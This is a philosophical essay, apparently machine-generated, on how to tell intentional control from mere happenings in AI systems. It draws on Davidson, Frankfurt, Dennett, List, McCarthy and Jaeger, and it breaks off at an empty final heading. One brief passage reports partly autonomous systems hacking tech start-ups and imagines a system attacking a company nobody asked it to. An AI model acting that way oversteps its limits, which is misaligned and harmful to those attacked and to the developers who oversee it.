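# Intentional control in artificial systems: what separates what a system does from what merely happens in it

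## Actions, reflexes and the kinds of control

Intentional control is the ability to start, stop or steer something because of what one wants and believes. People have it over only some of what goes on in them. They can raise an arm on purpose, for example, but digestion continues whatever they want. Philosophers distinguish actions, which an agent performs, from events that merely happen to or in the agent. Engineers now build systems that write, plan, run other programs and move robot limbs, and it is an open question which processes in these systems, if any, are under intentional control. The available tests for this come from a debate about human bodies.

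In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a woman's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. Something must be left over, because arms also go up when nobody raises them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whom someone tickles. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume thought that the remainder was a desire or an act of will that causes the movement. Gilbert Ryle later objected that if willing is something a person does, it needs another act of will behind it, and so on without end, while if willing merely occurs, it is hard to see how it could turn a movement into an action. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, reject the subtraction because they deny that an action is a movement with something added.

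### Davidson's causes and the climber's nerves

Donald Davidson gave the modern version of the causal answer in a 1963 article, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". On his account, a person acts from a desire for some end and a belief that the action will bring it about. Davidson called this pair the primary reason and held that it both makes sense of the action and causes it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber, wanting a haircut and believing that Gus will give him one. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair would make the trip sensible, but he may have gone only for the haircut. Davidson held that only causation could account for this difference, with the trip caused by Larry's desire for a haircut and not by his desire for soda.

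Davidson's opponents thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but that nobody could count as intentionally signalling a turn without wanting to signal one. Davidson replied that a logical connection between two descriptions does not stop one event from causing the other. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, yet the exposure and the burn are separate things. Other critics accept his challenge to explain which of a person's reasons she acted on, but they answer it without mental causes. On their view, if Mary would have eaten the asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then health was her reason. This answer is practical for studying machines, since one can vary the circumstances and watch what changes before settling what a belief or a desire consists of.

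Later causalists added intention to the causal chain. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone may want clean teeth and know that this takes a visit to the dentist, but never go; an intention settles the matter. In what philosophers now call the standard story, desire and belief together cause an intention, which causes the movement.

Every version faces the problem that the right states can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson gave the best-known example in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go on purpose; it happened to him. Philosophers call such a path a deviant causal chain. Deviance can also occur after an intentional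 action. In another of Davidson's examples, a would-be killer shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but few would say that he killed the victim intentionally.

A fairly promising repair for the pigs case is to count an outcome as intentional only if it roughly follows the agent's plan. The climber case is harder to repair. Alfred Mele proposed that the intention must be the immediate cause of the movement, with no attack of nerves in between. Christopher Peacocke and others instead required the movement to be sensitive to the agent's circumstances. A man who lets go on purpose grips differently if the rope turns out to be sticky, and changes course if he notices a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber would do neither. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify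 the right kind of causal path. Audi, in *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, judges causation by an intention too simple an answer to Wittgenstein's question, though he allows that intentionality may still be crucial. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, goes further and advises giving up the attempt to repair the causal account. He argues that control identifies agency, and that a theory about the causes of a movement leaves control out.

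### Frankfurt's guidance and the spider

Di Nucci takes his alternative from Harry Frankfurt's article "The Problem of Action" (1978). Frankfurt thought that causalists were wrong to focus on what precedes a movement, because whether it is an action depends on what happens while it unfolds. In Carter's summary, Frankfurt counts behaviour as purposive when its course can be adjusted to compensate for interfering forces, and as action when the agent guides those adjustments. The widening of a pupil as the light fades is purposive but is not an action, because a mechanism in the eye makes the adjustment rather than the person.

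An agent can guide a process without intervening in it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car coasts downhill by gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to step in. An observer therefore cannot tell whether a process is guided just by watching it run smoothly. To find out, the observer has to disturb the process or have good grounds for saying what would happen if someone did.

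When a spider walks across a table, it directs its own legs; when someone else moves them, the same motions merely happen to it. Frankfurt held that this is the same contrast as the one between a person's raising an arm and the arm's going up, so no explanation of the contrast can rely on faculties that spiders lack. Forming intentions in the light of reasons seems to be such a faculty. The slides for *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* present this as an objection to Davidson's view, which ties action to reasons, but then question whether spiders really lack intentions, citing research on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. If spiders do plan, the example no longer counts against Davidson, though Frankfurt's point about timing still holds.

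The two accounts can also explain different distinctions. *Action* (2002), an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, arranges behaviour in levels: involuntary behaviour at the bottom, then goal-directed activity such as the spider's, then intentional action, and at the top the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. On that arrangement, guidance separates what an agent does from what merely happens in it, and Davidson's beliefs and desires separate intentional action from other goal-directed activity. Frankfurt does not explain what counts as the "agent". His pupil case depends on telling the person's guidance from that of a part of the person, and his definition gives no way to do so. With animals, intuition is usually firm enough to settle the matter. But a data centre contains many regulators, such as fans that respond to heat and software that reroutes work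 around a failed chip, and someone has to decide which of them, if any, carry out guidance by the system.

### Direct and indirect control

People have different kinds of control over what they do on purpose. Arthur Danto observed that people do many things by doing something else, such as moving a stone by pushing against it. If every action worked like this, nobody could ever begin, so there must be some actions that a person does without doing something else first. Danto called these basic actions. Direct control is likewise the ability to change a function at will, without first doing something else, while indirect control is the ability to change it only by way of something else. A function here means any process or output of a person or a system, whether or not it is under control.

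The distinction between direct and indirect control is intuitive but hard to define. A woman whose left arm is paralysed can push it along a chosen path with her right. Her intention guides both arms from start to finish, yet she controls only the right one directly. Mele suggested that in direct control the intention must work without any further action in between. But an ordinary arm movement comes about through muscle contractions, and since those contractions serve to move the arm, they may count as earlier actions, in which case hardly any movement would be directly controlled. Jennifer Hornsby and others answer that the action is the moving of the arm, which begins inside the body, and that the visible movement is its result. A more practical solution is to define basic actions by the simplest commands a person can follow. Most people can obey "raise your arm" but not an order to tighten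 one named muscle, although somebody who has practised may manage it. Under this definition, whether a person controls a movement directly depends on skill and can change.

William Alston, writing about belief, divided voluntary control more finely. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a course handout on his argument, describes the grades. Basic control covers what one can "just do", such as raising an arm. Non-basic immediate control covers what one can do right away by doing something else, such as opening a door. Long-range control covers what takes repeated efforts over a considerable time, with other activities in between, such as losing weight. Basic control is the same as direct control, and the other two grades are indirect. According to the handout, Alston implicitly requires that a person with control be able both to do the thing and to refrain from it, and that their attempts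 usually succeed. Occasional success counts only as influence.

| Function | Kind of control | How a person changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an arm | Direct | By raising it |
| Breathing | Direct within limits; otherwise it runs by itself | By holding or quickening the breath, until the reflex wins |
| Heart rate | Indirect, often immediate | By climbing stairs, or by sitting down and breathing slowly |
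| Falling asleep | Indirect and unreliable | By lying down in a dark, quiet room |
| Believing a chosen proposition | Not direct; at most indirect and slow, and rarely successful | By choosing what evidence to look at and what company to keep |

Breathing is involuntary most of the time but can be voluntary for a minute, so a process is best called involuntary when it runs without the system's aims starting, stopping or steering it. Heart rate may come under some voluntary control with training such as biofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their pulse. Falling asleep does not meet Alston's demand for regular success, because on a bad night people try to sleep and cannot.

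Belief is the disputed entry. Bernard Williams thought that nobody could believe at will, and that this was no mere fact about human equipment, as the inability to blush at will is. Beliefs aim at truth. Someone who could acquire a belief at will could acquire it whether or not it was true, and would know as much; but then the person could hardly go on regarding it as a belief. The handout probes the argument at several joints. One of Williams's steps is that whoever can believe at will must be able to know, of some particular belief, that it arose that way. People know that they can forget things, however, without ever being able to know of some particular fact that they have forgotten it and still do. (The rejoinder is that forgetting is not an action, and that people know what they can do by doing it.)

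Alston relied more on cases than on concepts. Nobody can just adopt a belief that is obviously false. Looking for more evidence makes no difference to most beliefs from perception or memory, and where it does, people rarely look in order to reach a particular conclusion. Long campaigns of self-persuasion mostly fail. Salmieri and Bayer (2013), in *How We Choose Our Beliefs*, reply that Alston wrongly takes choosing a belief to mean assenting to one specific proposition. Even if they are right, we still have much less direct control over our beliefs than over our arms. That need not be a defect, given Williams's point about truth, because a belief that changed whenever its owner wished would be of little use as a guide to the world.

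### A working version from the criminal law

Courts cannot wait for philosophers to agree, and American criminal law has had a usable form of the distinction for decades. Under section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template on which states have drawn for their own statutes, nobody is guilty of an offence unless the liability rests on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on failure to perform an act of which the person was physically capable. The section then lists what is not voluntary:

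- a reflex or convulsion
- a bodily movement during unconsciousness or sleep
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion
- any other bodily movement that does not come from the person's own "effort or determination", whether by conscious choice or by habit

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-201* repeats the list almost word for word. The Australian code, in the Attorney-General's Department's *4.2 Voluntariness*, states the rule positively: conduct is voluntary only if it is a product of the person's will. Its examples of involuntary conduct include spasms and acts during sleep.

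The American wording settles some questions that philosophers still argue over. It counts habitual acts as voluntary, so a driver who changes gear without thinking has acted voluntarily. It does not count acts under hypnosis, presumably because the aim came from somebody else. Yet a hypnotised person may carry out a long and well-adjusted series of movements, which seems to involve guidance in Frankfurt's sense. The conduct only has to include a voluntary act. A driver who has a seizure at the wheel does nothing voluntary at the moment of the crash, but getting into the car knowing that seizures were likely was voluntary, and a court may consider that. In effect, the law holds people responsible for what they control indirectly as well as directly. The weak spot in the wording is the catch-all at the end of the list, which relies on the words "effort or determination" but defines neither.

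### The functions of an artificial system

To carry the distinction over to machines one needs a list of what there is to control. The clearest case is a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. It runs on a neural network, which is a very large arrangement of simple calculations whose results feed into one another. From the outside inwards, such a system has these functions:

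- Final outputs are what the system delivers to the world, such as a written answer, an instruction to another program or, in a robot, a signal to a motor.
- The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer and draws on as it continues.
- Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input, and they change with every input.
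- Weights are the stored numbers that fix how the network turns inputs into activations; training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay as they are.
- Hardware is the physical machinery underneath, with its chips, memory, power supply and cooling.

A body part's location is a poor guide to whether a person can control it. People can control their lungs, which are deep inside the body, but can't move a paralysed arm. It is also possible to control something indirectly without controlling it directly. A person can lose weight by dieting, and a model with access to the right tools might similarly change its weights by starting a new round of training.

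Whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether it controls any given item on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard conception on which agency goes with acting intentionally and for reasons. One can accept this conception without accepting Davidson's causal theory of what such acting consists in. Humans are agents, but they do not widen their pupils in the way they raise their arms. Similarly, even if a language model is shown to be an agent, by whatever standard, whether it controls its answers, its chain of thought and its activations must still be examined case by case.

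Control is also distinct from consciousness. A person deep in conversation may let go of a sweet wrapper with small, idle finger movements that she does not notice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as action in a weak sense. Conversely, people can feel their hearts pounding without being able to slow them at will. The strongest challenge to separating control from awareness comes from Anscombe, who held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves. On the view that grew out of her work, this practical knowledge is part of what makes a movement an intentional action. Sarah Paul proposes more modestly that a person is aware of an intention and infers from it what she is about to do, so the knowledge accompanies the action but is not part of what makes it intentional. Even Anscombe's stronger view requires only knowledge of what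 one is doing, which a system might conceivably have whether or not it feels anything.

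## The view that a system has control if that best explains what it does

One way to decide whether a system does something on purpose is to compare explanations. If we can explain its behaviour much better by citing its beliefs and desires than by describing its mechanisms, we have reason to think it acts intentionally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea for minds of every kind, and the philosopher Christian List has since turned it into a checklist for artificial systems. List's subject is free will, but one of his conditions for it is control over one's own actions, and his account of that control distinguishes raising an arm from digesting.

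### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do. Most people predict what an alarm clock will do this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need physics to predict what it would do if it were filled with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

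Dennett held that anything is a believer in the full sense of the word if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. The strategy works for people, most mammals and, to some extent, clams. It also works for a chess computer, which we can predict will not take a knight if it sees that it would lose a rook by doing so. The strategy might seem to work for everything, even a lectern, which behaves as it should if it wants to stay exactly where it is. Dennett excluded the lectern because attributing this desire to it does not help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we invented the desire to fit.

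A harder worry is that the need for the stance depends on who is looking. Engineers can predict a thermostat without it, and Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could do the same with us, predicting every movement on Wall Street from the particles alone. This seems to imply that we have beliefs from one observer's point of view but not from another's. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. But unless they also saw that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market, they would have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

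The stance also gives a rough test of whether a system controls a particular function. Someone's beliefs and desires help a great deal in predicting when she will raise an arm, but hardly at all in predicting how fast her stomach will empty.

### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
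- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its intentional states, such as its beliefs, desires and intentions, are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three, unlike a sleepwalker. List checks for the three with Dennett's method but interprets its success differently. For Dennett, being an agent consists in being predictable from the intentional stance. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the stance as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, much as physicists treat gravity's success in explaining things as evidence that gravity exists.

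In the preprint of *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) asked whether viewing a system as an agent that chooses and controls its actions is indispensable to explaining what it does. In the later version, he asks only for good explanatory reasons to view it that way, although he returns to a stricter standard for very simple machines.

On the first condition, List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of how things should be or as rankings of possible outcomes. Critics say that language models have neither, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and merely continue statistical patterns in text. In reply, List draws on Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text may still develop internal states that work as beliefs, since representing the world accurately helps with prediction.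 Whether a given model has developed such states is then largely an empirical question.

List argues that the second condition follows almost directly from the first. To explain why somebody voted for a party, a political scientist assumes that the voter faced several parties, compared them in the light of her preferences and picked one. Explanations of this type always assume options, and people who ask about machines usually want one too. For example, they ask why a self-driving car drove through the junction rather than stopping. List concludes that once we have good reason to explain a system as an agent, we have good reason to credit it with alternatives. This does not quite follow, because a useful explanation can rest on a false assumption, as when an electrician tells a customer that lightning wants the best way to ground. The second condition therefore needs more support, and List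 offers a separate argument about determinism to provide it.

### Causes that make a difference

The third condition matters most for telling actions from involuntary processes. Following work by List and Peter Menzies, List counts a mental state as the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without the mental state, the person would not have acted in that way.
2. With the same mental state in slightly different circumstances, the person would still have acted in that way.

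Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without that intention, her arm would have stayed down. With it, she would still have raised her arm if she had been in a different chair or voted a minute later. Digestion fails the first of these tests, because her stomach would digest her lunch whether or not she wanted it to.

List supports the test with John Campbell's idea of a control variable, a quantity whose changes lead to systematic changes in some outcome, as turning the knob on a radio changes the volume. Campbell holds that mental states are control variables for human actions. He also holds that physical states of the brain implement those mental states, but that there are no control variables for the actions at the physical level. Exact neural states are too fine-grained to be control variables. For example, someone who wants a colleague to vote yes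 will get further with arguments than by interfering with individual neurons.

The two counterfactuals handle Davidson's climber fairly well. His wish to be rid of the weight unnerves him until his hands loosen. He would have kept his grip without the wish, so the first counterfactual is true. But the second is false, because on other similar occasions the same wish would probably not loosen his hands. The test would wrongly count the loosening as controlled only if the climber's nerves failed every time he had the wish.

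Blushing is more of a problem for this view. Embarrassed people blush and, in similar circumstances, people who aren't embarrassed don't, so embarrassment makes the difference. Yet nobody can blush at will. For someone to control an outcome, then, the mental state that makes the difference has to be an intention or aim that the outcome would fulfil. List's committee member has such an intention, but List's general condition requires only intentional states, and embarrassment about a remark is plausibly one of those. A machine could have something like a blush too. A chatbot might use shorter words whenever it represents the user as a child. The representation makes the difference to the words, but the chatbot isn't choosing them on purpose unless shorter words serve some aim it has.

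With that correction, the test applies to machines quite easily. Suppose a program that books travel has the goal of finding the cheapest flight. An experimenter could change the goal to finding the fastest flight and leave everything else the same. If the program then books the fastest flights across many dates and airlines, the goal makes the difference to its bookings. The temperature of the chips may also change a little, but not in a way that serves the goal. The program would therefore control its bookings but not its temperature.

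List asks whether low-level states always best explain a system's actions, or whether what the system represents and aims at sometimes explains them better. Unlike brain scientists, engineers can set any activation in a neural network to any value, so they can check Campbell's claim about the physical level directly. If changing single activations has only scattered effects on what a system does, while changing its goal has orderly effects, the goal is the better place to look for control.

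### What determinism leaves open

A program's current state and inputs normally determine what it does next. If having alternatives means that more than one thing could happen next, an ordinary program seems to have none, and people in a deterministic world would have none either.

Some philosophers reply that "she could have done otherwise" only means that she would have done otherwise if she had tried. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, rejects this reading as too weak. Someone may have an obsession so deep that she cannot even try to do anything else. It may still be true that she would succeed if she tried, but we would hardly say that she is able to do otherwise. List therefore still requires that more than one action be possible, but he argues that what is possible depends on the level at which one describes the world.

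For example, suppose a system has two possible microstates, or complete physical descriptions, a1 and a2. It always does B after a1 and C after a2. Suppose also that a1 and a2 are the same when we describe the system only by its beliefs, aims and surroundings. Call this shared macrostate A. The system in A may do either B or C, since A is compatible with both.

List's general version uses a mapping, σ, which assigns to each microstate the macrostate that it realises. In the example, σ(a1) = σ(a2) = A. He calls a set of possible histories deterministic if any two that are the same up to some moment remain the same afterwards. The two physical histories in the example differ from the start, so the system is deterministic at the physical level. But when σ is applied to them, both begin with A and then diverge, so by the same definition the system is indeterministic at the level of agents.

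A plausible objection is that the second possibility only reflects missing detail. The description "a die in a cup" leaves open which of six faces the die will land on, though the exact throw settles it. Nobody thinks that the die has a choice. List would agree, because the die is not an agent. He holds that beliefs and aims are the right level for questions about what an agent can do because our best theories of human behaviour use that level. He also holds that these theories explain more about people than physics or neuroscience does. On his view, the difference between a1 and a2 has no place in a theory of agents, so a theory that leaves it out is not missing a detail.

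This is a reasonable defence of A as a real state of the system. But it means that the branching does nothing to show that a system chooses. The case for choice then rests entirely on the claim that the system is an agent, and even if it is one, the branching can be of the wrong kind. Language models usually pick each fragment of text by a weighted random draw, using random numbers that the computer calculates from a starting number called the seed. Two runs of a model may differ only in the seed, yet one may answer yes and the other no. Both answers were open at the level of what the model represents and aims at, but the result was determined by the seed, which is neither a belief nor an aim.

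The difficulty arises even without random numbers. If A includes everything a system wants and believes, then a1 and a2 differ in something else, so the system's wants and beliefs do not explain why it did B rather than C. This is hard to reconcile with the condition of causal control. List could reply that the system forms an intention after A and that this intention makes the difference, but A leaves open which intention forms. Predictable choices also pose a problem. List writes that he dislikes alcohol and always orders something else, so his friends can predict his order, but he insists that he still chooses. On his own model, though, an alcoholic drink is open to him only if some microstate compatible with his preferences leads to his ordering one. If all of those microstates lead to his ordering juice, the model gives him no alternative.

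Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, attacks List's model itself. List had said that one could refute him by showing that determinism at the physical level rules out doing otherwise at the agential level. Gebharter claims to show this with a simple probabilistic model, using assumptions he thinks List is committed to.

Still, one can ask what a system controls without settling this dispute. The two counterfactuals concern what would happen if the system's aims were different, and they can be true of a fully deterministic machine. List is therefore right that "it only follows its program" is a poor argument against control, whether or not his account of alternatives is correct.

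### The chess computer and the thermostat

List's checklist may seem too easy to pass, because systems that few people would credit with free will seem to pass it. A chess computer considers the legal moves and plays the one that its objective function, a formula for scoring outcomes, ranks highest. One would describe an agent with options and a goal in the same way. One can even say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer.

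List would not do so either. He says we should treat a system as a choosing agent only where this explains its behaviour clearly better than leaving agency out. We can explain a thermostat as a mechanical device. We can also describe the chess computer as a machine that passes from each position to exactly one next position by a fixed rule, without mentioning goals or options. These explanations are feasible and arguably simpler, so we would be over-interpreting the machines if we said they made choices. We usually cannot explain what humans do without talking about choice. List adds that the same would be true of an AI system so complex that non-intentional explanations of it are practically infeasible.

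The answer is convincing for the thermostat. The "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests why. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and there is probably no single physiological mechanism that covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. The animal's desire for food and its beliefs about how to get it unite the behaviour. In a thermostat, one simple mechanism already covers every case, so the supposed desire for warmth adds no further unity.

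It is less convincing for the chess computer. There is a rule that takes each position to the next, but nobody could write it out position by position. In practice, one has to say that the machine plays whichever move scores best, and that explanation refers to the goal again. List partly concedes this in a footnote, where he also cites formal work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues on distinguishing the two kinds of explanation. Dennett counted computers among the things for which the intentional stance is often the only practical one. He also saw no sharp line between a thermostat and us. If a thermostat is gradually given a way to see people shivering, some geographical information and the job of buying its own fuel, its internal states become harder and harder to interpret as being about anything other than heating a room, but no single step turns it into a believer.

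Whether a non-intentional explanation is feasible can also change without any change in the system. Suppose a new tool let engineers trace each of a language model's answers to its causes in the network. A non-intentional explanation that was infeasible would become feasible. But it would be absurd to say that the model had lost control of its answers because engineers had acquired better software. List can avoid this conclusion because he treats explanation only as evidence of control. Infeasibility is weak evidence, though. No one can explain a storm molecule by molecule either, yet forecasters explain storms by pressure and temperature, without attributing desires to them. When the lowest-level explanation of a system is infeasible, there are usually higher-level explanations that involve no agent, including those of Dennett's design stance.

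As it stands, then, infeasibility depends mostly on how clever the observer is. Better evidence comes from facts about the system that would still hold if the observer became cleverer, such as whether its behaviour changes in an orderly way with its goal, and whether it uses quite different means to the same end. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, distinguishes accounts on which an AI system's agency depends only on its pattern of behaviour from realist accounts, which require actual representations inside it. Shea thinks realist accounts should also require some unity of purpose. If List wants agency to be real and not just convenient to ascribe, he has reason to accept both requirements.

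### McCarthy's engineering version

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had already proposed a criterion of this more internal kind. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. First the system works out which actions are available and what would result from each. Then it picks the action whose result it prefers, and carries it out. For two actions x and y in a situation s, the rule is:

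Choose(x, y, s) = x if the system prefers Result(x, s) to Result(y, s); otherwise y.

In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" can do one thing that leaves him with two million dollars or another that leaves him with one million. He always prefers to be richer, so he will do the first. Nothing about this is random, but to decide, John needs a theory of what would happen if he did either thing, and that theory does not specify which he will do.

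In McCarthy's version, the alternatives are therefore part of how the system itself represents its situation. In List's example, B and C are both open because a theorist describes the system coarsely, whether or not the system has ever considered either. McCarthy's version is easier to apply to a machine, and it avoids the objection about missing detail, because a system can compare two options even if the comparison is bound to favour one of them.

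On this account, chess programs have a simple sort of free will. A program for noughts and crosses has it too if it considers its possible moves. But a program that played identically by looking up each position in a table would not have it. Ken Thompson had built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy concluded that whether a system has free will depends on its structure and not only on its behaviour. He also disagreed with Dennett's claim that a system must be complex to have free will.

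Behaviour can still provide evidence about structure. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to knock a prize off a shelf, to the left or to the right. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 combinations. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then did well on the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it could work out where the prize would go. McCarthy reasoned similarly about chess. No table could hold all the positions with more than a few pieces on the board, so he conjectured that a successful program must compare consequences. This is also an argument from infeasibility, but it concerns what the system could store rather than what an observer could explain, so it is evidence about the system.

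McCarthy's criterion is too narrow for intentional action in general. It sensibly excludes the blink reflex and includes deciding whether to push through a bush that might scratch one's eyes. But McCarthy accepted that much human action involves no comparison of consequences, and that people often practise an action so that they no longer have to make one. A driver who changes gear without thinking would fail his test, though under the *Model Penal Code* the same driver acts voluntarily. Comparing options is good evidence of control, but a system may have control without doing so.

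### Martela's claim about present systems

List avoids saying that any existing machine has free will, but Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, says that some do. He considers agents that combine a language model with memory and components for planning and carrying out plans. Such an agent sets itself goals, breaks them into concrete plans and adjusts its tactics in response to what it senses. Martela applies List's three conditions to Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictitious drone, and concludes that both have "functional free will". (List would drop the word "functional", since it suggests that there is some better, physical kind.) The Debrief quotes Martela as saying that we need to assume free will in the latest agents to understand them and predict their behaviour. He thinks the approach applies broadly to today's language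 models, but he examined only these two cases.

Spitenik is hypothetical, so it can show only that a drone with the abilities Martela gives it would qualify. Voyager is a real program, so researchers can test it. In agents of this type, the current goal is usually a piece of text that one component writes and the others read. An experimenter could replace "find iron" with "build a shelter" and see whether the agent's moves follow the new goal in many different landscapes. If they do, the goal makes the difference to the moves, which is stronger evidence of control than the convenience of talking as if the agent had free will.

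Critics would still object that such a goal is not really the agent's own. A separate question is what exactly would have control. List attributes free will to the whole system that makes the choices, as with a person rather than her brain. In Voyager's case, the whole system includes the memory and the planner as well as the language model. Its success in the experiment would be evidence that this whole system controls its moves in the game. It would not show whether the language model controls its own activations, just as a person's control over her arm does not show whether she can control the firing of a particular nerve.

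## The view that control requires goals of the system's own

Some philosophers and biologists hold that a system acts only if it serves ends of its own, and that so far only living things have any. On this view, Voyager would not be acting even if its moves followed whatever goal an experimenter gave it, because the goal would still be the experimenter's. One influence on these thinkers is the philosopher Hans Jonas. Frank explains in *Why organisms are more than machines* that Jonas's 1966 book *The Phenomenon of Life* opposed the idea that organisms are just complicated molecular machines.

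### Self-production and the goal of staying alive

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, builds the case from a single free-living cell. The cell makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids out of what it takes in. The proteins work only if they fold correctly, which requires the chemistry inside the cell to stay within narrow limits. The cell maintains this chemistry by regulating what crosses its membrane. The membrane and its pumps are made of the same fats and proteins, so each part depends on the others and helps to produce them. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it consumes energy, but it does not build the structures that channel the energy.

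In Jaeger's view, self-production gives the cell a goal. The cell must keep working or it will die, so some things are good for it and others bad, without anyone outside the cell deciding which. A bacterium that swims towards food is therefore, he thinks, acting on its own behalf. Jaeger calls this natural agency and says it requires no thought or intention.

He accepts that algorithms can have purposes, and that some can choose between tasks without human help. But people supply the instructions, the objectives, the data and the computer, so whatever the algorithm does, it does for them. It also has nothing to lose, since its owners can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) similarly denies that current systems have genuine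 agency, because they operate within objectives that somebody programmed in advance.

This is less obvious for systems that learn. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares ordinary control systems, which continually measure how far they are from a target, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The learning program also evaluates whether its behaviour was good, based on the results over time. Evaluation is then part of the system's own activity, though the reward function, which defines what counts as good, still comes from outside.

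Jaeger also wrote that language models could never set their own goals, but AI agents now regularly set themselves sub-goals that nobody foresaw. *Do AI agents have minds?*, a philosopher's essay in Information Age, accepts this but denies that it makes them agents. A footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender means nothing without the larger goal of scoring, and scoring is only making a ball cross a line unless somebody is playing football. In the same way, the essay argues, an AI system's sub-goals mean nothing apart from the aims of the people who programmed and instructed it. On this view, to count as an agent, the system would need goals that don't depend on human aims for their meaning.

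Some of Jaeger's other claims have not held up. He expected AI to depend on people to mediate its effects on the world for the foreseeable future, but Information Age lists the hacking of tech start-ups among the recent feats of partly autonomous systems. His main claim is conceptual, so no such feat can refute it. However, if a system broke into a company that nobody had asked it to attack, and its developers were horrified, it could be acting "on their behalf" only in the sense that they had built it and switched it on.

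### Felt needs and voluntary action

Another version of the view requires feelings. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, start from the body's need to keep many quantities within limits, such as a human core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 °C. Reflexes and instincts usually manage this, but in a burning building normal breathing no longer keeps the gases in the blood in balance. Animals that felt nothing would behave more or less at random and escape only by luck. An animal that feels itself suffocating can tell whether its actions are working and try something else before it is too late. Solms and colleagues consider this the basis of choice and voluntary action.

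They add that an animal cannot simply minimise its total need. If it scored 8 out of 10 for both overheating and suffocation, it could lower the total of 16 by avoiding the flames and then die from lack of oxygen. It therefore has to keep its needs separate and put one first, depending on the circumstances. Someone giving a long lecture may not feel a full bladder until the end, when they can do something about it. The need that comes first is felt and guides voluntary behaviour, while stereotyped responses deal with the others.

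Unlike Jaeger's account, this one separates voluntary from involuntary functions within a single agent. It holds that breathing is automatic while it works and becomes voluntary when it stops working. That captures something real about breathing, but it is an odd way to distinguish the two. A child who holds her breath for a bet is not short of air when she starts, and people sign their names on purpose without feeling unsure how to do it. Solms and colleagues could say that some other need, perhaps a social one, lies behind each of these acts. But some need lies behind almost any behaviour, including much that is involuntary.

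Solms and colleagues have also designed an artificial agent along these lines. It must find resources in a simulated environment to meet three competing needs. It cannot directly observe the state of its simulated body, so it infers from limited signals which need is most pressing, then chooses a plan and adjusts it as it sees the results. They predict that the agent would keep returning to a place where the signals once accompanied relief, even after they no longer did, as zebrafish return to where they received cocaine. They admit that this would not prove that the agent feels anything, since an unfeeling agent with a faulty sensor might do the same. They base their case on the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

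It is unclear what feelings add to the account of control. We can test whether an agent's needs direct its behaviour by raising one need, leaving the others alone and watching what it does. Solms and colleagues think a feeling, in the plainest sense of the word, is just a state with the right functional features. If so, requiring feelings is the same as requiring the mechanism. If they are wrong, their agent might choose between its needs without feeling anything, and we would have no reason to think choosing requires feeling.

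### Verschure's six capacities

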